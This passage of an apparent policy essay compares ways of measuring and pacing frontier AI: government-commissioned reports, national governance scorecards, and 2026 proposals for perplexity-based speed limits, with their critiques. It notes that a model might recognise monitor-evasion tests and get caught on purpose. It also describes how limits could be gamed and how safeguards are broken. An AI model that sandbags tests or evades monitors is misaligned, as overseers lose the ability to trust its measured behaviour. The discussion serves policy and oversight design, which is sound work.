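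Governments are more closely connected to this report than to any of the others, because they commissioned it after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It also reached people who were shaping a law. The expert group that California's governor convened on frontier models cited the first edition in its own 2025 report, and the state's legislators built on that group's recommendations in SB 53. The group drew on many sources, so the citation does not show that the law would have been different without the first edition.

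A yearly review of published research is slow, so its makers have issued shorter updates between editions. A harder problem is that a minister can't track a written finding from year to year as easily as a number. For example, the finding that tests are becoming less reliable is more important than most of the figures in the AI Index, but it can't be plotted on a chart.

### Scorecards for countries

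The Global Index on Responsible AI covers governance in more detail than Stanford's Vibrancy Tool, which mostly counts papers on the subject. Local researchers collected evidence dated from November 2023 to September 2025, and Adeleke and colleagues describe several rounds of review, including checks for consistency between countries. The researchers found 376 policy frameworks, 828 government initiatives and 615 civil society initiatives. That is fewer than three frameworks per country across 17 policy subjects, though one broad law can count for several subjects.

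One of the score's five equally weighted dimensions is "Trust and Safety", which covers policy, civil society's engagement, and general conditions such as consumer protection and how peaceful the country is. "Safety and Security" is one of four policy indicators. If the three parts counted equally, and so did the indicators within each part, safety policy would make up about 1.7% of a country's score and peacefulness about 1.3%.

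The researchers count only policies from national governments, but they sometimes accept international law as equivalent. An EU member can therefore get credit for the AI Act, while the United States gets none for California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, even though those laws bind the companies that build most of the leading models. This makes sense for an index of national governments, but it would mislead a reader who took the American score as a guide to the rules OpenAI faces.

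Critics usually say that such scorecards count policies rather than effects. Adeleke and colleagues changed the second edition partly in response. The first edition looked mainly at whether a framework existed and how enforceable it was. Researchers now also check whether the framework exempts defence and security, and whether it provides for a budget, monitoring and a body to carry it out. These checks are an improvement, but they still don't measure what the policies achieve.

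One part of the index does concern conduct. A country loses points if its government uses AI in ways the researchers class as an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, biometric surveillance or cyberattacks. The researchers can record one case in each of seven categories. The evidence has to be public, and Adeleke and colleagues concede that it may be scarce where civil society is weak or the state restricts information. A secretive government could therefore lose fewer points than an open one that does the same things. The researchers keep the penalty because they think governments have a duty not to harm people with AI as well as to pass laws, and a flawed penalty is probably better than a high score for a government that claims to regulate AI but uses it to watch its citizens.

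They are also more careful about trends than most index makers. Because the method changed, they compare only matching indicators with the first edition, not overall scores.

The AGILE Index (AI Governance International Evaluation) covers fewer countries. Its four pillars are the level of AI development, the environment for governance, the policy instruments, and their effectiveness. Effectiveness is a promising inclusion, but it is hard to measure with data that exist for 40 countries. The index also accounts for a country's exposure to AI risks. Records of AI incidents depend heavily on press coverage, so a country with active journalists can look more exposed than one without them.

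Like the other country indexes, neither scorecard covers the behaviour of models.

### A single number for a speed limit

In late 2026, a different idea came from the companies themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published a measure of how the company's models had improved and proposed that developers use it to set shared safety standards. Developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specified milestone. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

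Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, a word or part of a word, the model gives every possible token a probability. The researcher then checks what probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on for n tokens:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had to choose between four equally likely tokens each time. A better model might give them 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a lower perplexity of about 2.5. Researchers usually plot the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.92 for the second.

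*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, gave a warning that no annual ranking of countries could have given. It used OpenAI's measurements of the loss on a sample of the company's own code, for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. By the paper's calculations, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times faster.

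#### A low number and a weak model

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it to set a limit.

The most damaging objection is that loss describes only the first of the two stages in which companies train a model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for good results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) summarises figures that Kaplan used, which show how much can happen in the second stage. The capability score in these figures is Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI makes by combining benchmarks.

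| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit between 0.90 and 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan thinks loss gives a rough minimum for what a model can do, but no maximum. A speed limit needs the maximum, because if a model with a poor loss can still be very capable, a company can obey the limit and still build the kind of model it was meant to prevent.

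A test on other companies' models suggests how large this hole is. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how capability depended on perplexity and release date in 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 for the best open models overall. A limit on perplexity could therefore at most halve the pace, with an uncertainty range of about a third to three-quarters. That assumes the pattern holds for the leading closed models and that companies don't respond to the limit, though they surely would.

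Kaplan expects AI companies to respond to a limit on pretraining by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, and thinks this could make AI less safe. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If progress through reinforcement learning is more dangerous than the same amount of progress through pretraining, a limit on pretraining alone could leave the world worse off while the official number looks good. The evidence that reinforcement learning is more dangerous is thin so far, and comes from a company that the limit would apply to.

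Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), who work at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, accept in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that the measure is incomplete. They would still welcome the limit as a start, because companies could add rules for the second stage later. Pachocki had also listed advances outside pretraining among the proposal's problems, and had suggested combining perplexity with other measurements. The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether an incomplete limit would lead to a better one or take its place.

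#### Making a good model look bad

A company would want its model to have a low perplexity on a leaderboard but a high one under a limit, and it is much easier to make a model look worse than to make it better. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. One very low probability can raise perplexity sharply. If the model in the example above gave the third token a probability of 1/1,000 instead of 1/8, the product would be 1/8,000 and the perplexity would rise from 4 to 20, even though its other two predictions had not changed.

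Anyone who looked would notice a model without a Z. Harder cases, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, could be honest engineering. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data and try to bring out any ability a company had hidden. Confidentiality is less of an obstacle than it was for the AI Safety Index, because auditors can check a limit in private and publish only whether the company kept to it, though legislators would then have to trust the auditor.

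The differences between companies' measurements are probably the easiest problem to solve. Anthropic's curve and OpenAI's can't be compared directly because the companies split text into different tokens and test on different data. A third party could test all the models on the same texts and adjust for how each model splits them. When Ivanov did this for the open models, the type of text, such as code or web pages, made little difference.

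#### What a limit needs

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set out what a measure must do before it can support a limit. Restricting what it measures has to slow AI progress substantially, even when companies rearrange their work to avoid the restriction, and experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. They proposed these conditions for a different measure, the share of computing power that a company spends on making AI more capable, but the same conditions can be used to judge perplexity. A perplexity limit would slow progress, though perhaps by less than half. Without auditors, companies could easily evade it. Experts would mostly agree on the number itself, but not on every case of suspected cheating.

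An advantage of the share of computing power is that it covers both stages of training. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that cuts the share from 66% to 20% and uses much of the freed capacity to serve customers. They say their basic accounting method would not withstand determined cheating, but estimate that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. The measure is weakest in its definition, because somebody must decide whether an experiment counts as capability research or safety research. Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases as capability research, which makes the rule harder to evade but could discourage some useful safety work.

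The total computing power used in training, which existing laws rely on, does worse on the same test. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic disclosed it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's law uses the same figure as its threshold for a frontier model, so it may now miss some of the best models.

These yardsticks measure capability, or the effort that goes into it, rather than safety. In Pachocki's proposal, safety comes from a milestone that developers must reach before crossing a limit, but nobody has put a number on that milestone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They did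 say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Kaplan's alternative is more specific about this. Faisal reports that it combines a capability score for finished models, a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, and direct tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, with outside auditors inside the companies checking all three. The monitoring tests matter most for the missing milestone. A rule could, for example, bar a company from training a more capable model until its monitors catch a set share of planted sabotage attempts. But a model that recognises the test might get caught on purpose, so the share caught would be less trustworthy for the models that most need a limit.

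The British measure of how long experts need to break a model's safeguards might support a narrower rule. A regulator could require safeguards to withstand expert attack for a minimum number of hours before a model is released. The most obvious way for companies to meet that requirement would be to build stronger safeguards, whereas the easiest way to raise perplexity is to spoil a few predictions. The regulator would have to use its own testers and keep their methods secret. It would also have to test again after release, because a safeguard that takes people seven hours to break this year may take an AI agent a few minutes next year.
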